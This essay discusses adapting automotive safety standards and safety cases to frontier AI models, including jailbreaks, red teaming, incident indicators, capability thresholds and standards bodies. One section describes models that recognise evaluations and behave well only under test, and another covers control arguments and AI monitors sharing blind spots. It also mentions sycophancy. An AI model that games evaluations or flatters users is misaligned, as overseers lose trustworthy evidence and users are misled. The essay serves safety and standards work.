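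One remedy is for a second team to write a "risk case" arguing that the system is dangerous. McDermid and colleagues thought this might have considerable merit for advanced AI. A year later, Feakins and colleagues objected that Britain's defence ministry had reviewed and rejected the idea. Habli co-wrote both papers, so even the safety engineers closest to the subject have not settled what to recommend.

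Safety cases may be only a step toward firmer rules. Buhl and colleagues suggest that regulators could use safety cases to learn what works, then write precise rules for systems no longer at the frontier. Koopman's 2025 post on making UL 4600 "objective and repeatable" for regulators moves in a similar direction for cars. Rules for cars can draw on years of the same mistakes on the same kinds of road. Frontier models change faster, so a rule based on last year's model may not cover new capabilities.

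### Checklists, and users who search for weaknesses

Writing prompt elements like those in UL 4600 requires people who know what has gone wrong before. For general-purpose models, this knowledge has begun to accumulate. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) collects risks and countermeasures for use in future standards, and several other catalogues exist. These catalogues lack UL 4600's grading, under which a developer must explain why it left out an important item. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people could misuse their systems.

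Koopman said in *Just Turn Off All the Computers*, an episode of the engineering podcast Embedded, that he learned the value of checklists on a submarine. Before the first dive after leaving port, two people separately checked hundreds of valves and openings, any of which could kill the crew if it was in the wrong position. But he added that a checklist "does not replace thinking". Unlike a list of a submarine's valves, a checklist written before a language model is trained may leave out abilities the model later gains.

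One way engineers look beyond a list is the hazard and operability study, in which they go through a system's functions with prompts such as "omission" (it didn't do something it should have) and "commission" (it did something it shouldn't have). McDermid and colleagues propose developing similar prompts for general-purpose AI. They admit this is speculative, because it is harder to say what counts as a deviation when a system has no single intended function.

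ISO 21448's search for unknown unsafe scenarios is hard to apply to AI models for a different reason. Test drivers can estimate how often new hazards appear because roads and weather change fairly slowly, and discovering that drink cans confuse the radar does not make them roll in front of cars more often. With AI models, people search for prompts that defeat the safeguards, known as jailbreaks, and share them. A prompt that would come up by chance once in a billion conversations could be used a thousand times a day after someone posts it online.

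Developers hire experts to attack their models before release, a practice called red teaming. Like driving a car through Las Vegas at night to find out what confuses its camera, red teaming can find many weaknesses. It is much less useful for estimating how often the remaining weaknesses will cause problems, because that depends on what attackers do.

### Small failures as warnings

Field indicators are among the more promising things to borrow. Buhl and colleagues give the example of a safety case that relies on a model refusing harmful requests at a certain rate. The developer should measure the actual rate after release and update the safety case if the assumed rate was wrong. This measurement resembles a safety performance indicator (SPI) in UL 4600.

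To use it, the developer has to know which requests were harmful. If a model fails to recognise a harmful request, there is no refusal to count, just as a car that never detects a road worker has no record of one. The developer needs a separate check, such as having people read a sample of conversations, and users may reasonably object to having their conversations read.

The threshold is also hard to set. McDermid and colleagues note that safety engineers may aim for at most one dangerous failure per million operations, while published tests showed jailbreaks succeeding in tens of percent of attempts. These rates aren't directly comparable, because the first is per operation and the second is per jailbreak attempt. If 10% of attempts succeed and only 1 conversation in 100,000 contains a serious attempt, one conversation in a million contains a successful jailbreak. If attempts become a hundred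 times more common, that rate rises to one in 10,000, even though the model hasn't changed.

They suggest counting how often a safeguard has to step in, because for the worst harms even one incident that gets past all the safeguards is too many. As with the freight train's paired obstacle detectors, adding safeguards helps much less if the same trick can defeat all of them. This is a real possibility when the safeguards are AI models trained on the same data.

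General-purpose models produce plenty of small failures to learn from, but the safety cases proposed for them mostly leave these out. *The BIG Argument for AI Safety Cases* (2025) finds that work on frontier models has focused almost exclusively on large-scale risks. Feakins and colleagues ask whether a badly specified goal becomes a hazard only when it could cause billions of dollars of damage. They mention sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear, which can do psychological harm without causing a catastrophe.

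Leaving out small harms discards evidence about larger ones. If a model flatters users because its training rewarded their approval, the same flaw might matter much more in a model that runs a company's computer systems. But minor failures may be poor evidence about the rarest dangers. Detecting road workers late leads fairly directly to hitting them, but a thousand rude answers provide almost no evidence about whether a model could help someone make a pathogen.

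Experts support incident reporting. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (2024) describes a survey of 76 specialists on 27 measures. Incident reporting with shared security information was one of three that stood out, along with outside audits and risk assessments before release.

### No human driver to compare with

Buhl and colleagues mention the human-driver benchmark as an example of a comparative objective. A human benchmark can work for a model with a defined job, such as reading X-rays, but it is unclear which human a general-purpose model should be compared with. A model that gives dangerous advice to millions of people isn't doing a job that any one person used to do.

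Developers often use marginal risk instead, the extra risk compared with some baseline. Ziosi and colleagues found that some developers use human performance as the baseline, some use an earlier state of the world, and others use their own previous model or a competitor's.

Comparing each new model only with the previous one can hide a steady increase in risk. If each model is allowed to be 10% riskier than the last, risk can grow by a factor of 2.6 over ten releases even though every model passes. Human drivers are a better baseline for self-driving cars because they change slowly and governments have counted their crashes for decades.

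Many frontier developers avoid the comparison by setting capability thresholds, which require stricter safeguards once a model can do certain dangerous things. Testing for a capability is easier than estimating the probability of a disaster. But Ziosi and colleagues object that the thresholds leave out much of what determines the risk, such as who might want to use the capability. American aviation guidance instead limits the probability directly, to one failure that would prevent a safe landing per billion flight-hours.

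### Systems that may recognise a test

A pedestrian detector does not perform better when it is being assessed, but Buhl and colleagues warn that advanced AI systems may change their behaviour to pass an evaluation, which would undermine most of the evidence in a safety case.

Suppose a model does something dangerous in 1 of every 100 ordinary tasks. If test tasks look just like ordinary ones, it has only a 5% chance of passing 300 tests. If it recognises nine out of ten tests and behaves well in those, its chance of passing all 300 rises to 74%. If it recognises every test, more testing will never expose the problem. ISO's formulas for test driving don't account for this, because they assume that the car behaves the same way during the test as afterwards.

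Researchers have offered several replies. Buhl and colleagues expect safety cases to rely more on evidence from inside the model or from its training, but wrote in 2024 that even developers did not understand their models well enough. A developer can also argue that its safeguards would contain the model even if it tried to cause harm. This argument does not depend on the model behaving well, and it resembles Koopman's "doer" and "checker" in a car. The safeguards still need to be tested against a model that is trying its best to defeat them.

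A third proposal is to let a trusted AI system judge whether another one is safe. McDermid and colleagues consider this highly questionable because two models with similar training may have the same blind spots.

### Harm that spreads

When a robotaxi makes a mistake, it endangers the people around it. The same software may be in a thousand other cars, but a company can ground them all after the first crash. Koopman and Wagner's proposal to launch under uncertainty and watch closely depends on early accidents being small enough for society to bear and happening in time for the company to respond.

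Frontier safety cases mostly concern events for which neither condition holds. Buhl and colleagues define catastrophic risk by examples such as tens of thousands of deaths or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers, but if the developer has published the weights, anyone with a copy can keep using the model. Switching off a model also does not take back instructions that someone has already copied.

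Such stakes are also hard to handle with the usual risk calculations. Feakins and colleagues observe that if a model had even a negligible chance of ending human life, the severity would seem to be infinite. They turn to the British principle of reducing risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which takes cost into account. But if the harm is infinite, no finite cost is out of proportion to it. Someone still has to decide how small a chance is acceptable, and UL 4600 leaves that decision to the company.

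### Who would write and revise such a standard?

*Safety cases for frontier AI* proposes a sensible way to handle rapid change. Its sample safety case includes a margin for improvements, such as a year of better tools and prompts, and the developer has to write a new safety case when the margin runs out. A standard could require such expiry dates without needing a new edition for every model. It would still need revision as people discovered new hazards, and UL's slower pace since 2023 suggests that regular revision is hard to sustain even for cars.

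*Frontier AI Regulation* (2023) called for lasting processes in which different interests would develop safety standards and keep refining them. UL's balance rules show one way to do this by limiting each group to a third of the seats where possible. Few companies develop frontier models, so the limit on developers would be easy to meet. Filling the other seats would be harder because, as Buhl and colleagues point out, much of the expertise is inside those companies. Government AI safety institutes could supply some of the expertise needed.

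Somebody would also have to persuade everyone to take part in developing a standard for general-purpose AI models. Koopman worked out that in the year he was building support for UL 4600, his travel averaged about 25 miles per hour, day and night, or roughly 220,000 miles in total.

### Practice in 2026

Sixteen developers promised in 2024 to publish safety frameworks, which are company-wide policies for managing the risks of their models. Feakins and colleagues report that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have included safety cases in their frameworks. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google also publish system cards, which describe a model's risks and the measures against them. A system card may contain much of the evidence a safety case needs, but it does not have to connect that evidence to a claim that the model is safe enough.

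The UK AI Security Institute made safety cases a research topic in 2024, and its researchers have since helped draft templates for them. One template is for arguing that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, and another is for arguing that safeguards would contain a model that tried to cause harm. The first kind of argument stops holding as models improve. Developers have already released models that triggered stricter security levels under the developers' own frameworks.

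Feakins and colleagues compare these levels with the integrity levels in ISO 26262, and would like them to be based on an industry standard. For now, each developer defines its own levels and decides how much remaining risk to accept. Outside assessors can examine the result, but they have no agreed equivalent of UL 4600 to check it against. Feakins and colleagues wrote in March 2026 that no standards body was guiding practice for frontier models the way standards bodies do in other industries.

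The closest document in preparation is probably ISO/IEC 22440. In *AI Hallucination Cases*, a July 2025 discussion on a mailing list for safety engineers, one contributor described it as much more detailed than the technical report that preceded it. But it covers neural networks as modules in safety-critical systems, so it is closer to ISO/PAS 8800 than to a standard for general-purpose models. There is also no agreement on what a standard for such models should contain. *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) found that opinions differed on which standards could make frontier AI safer.
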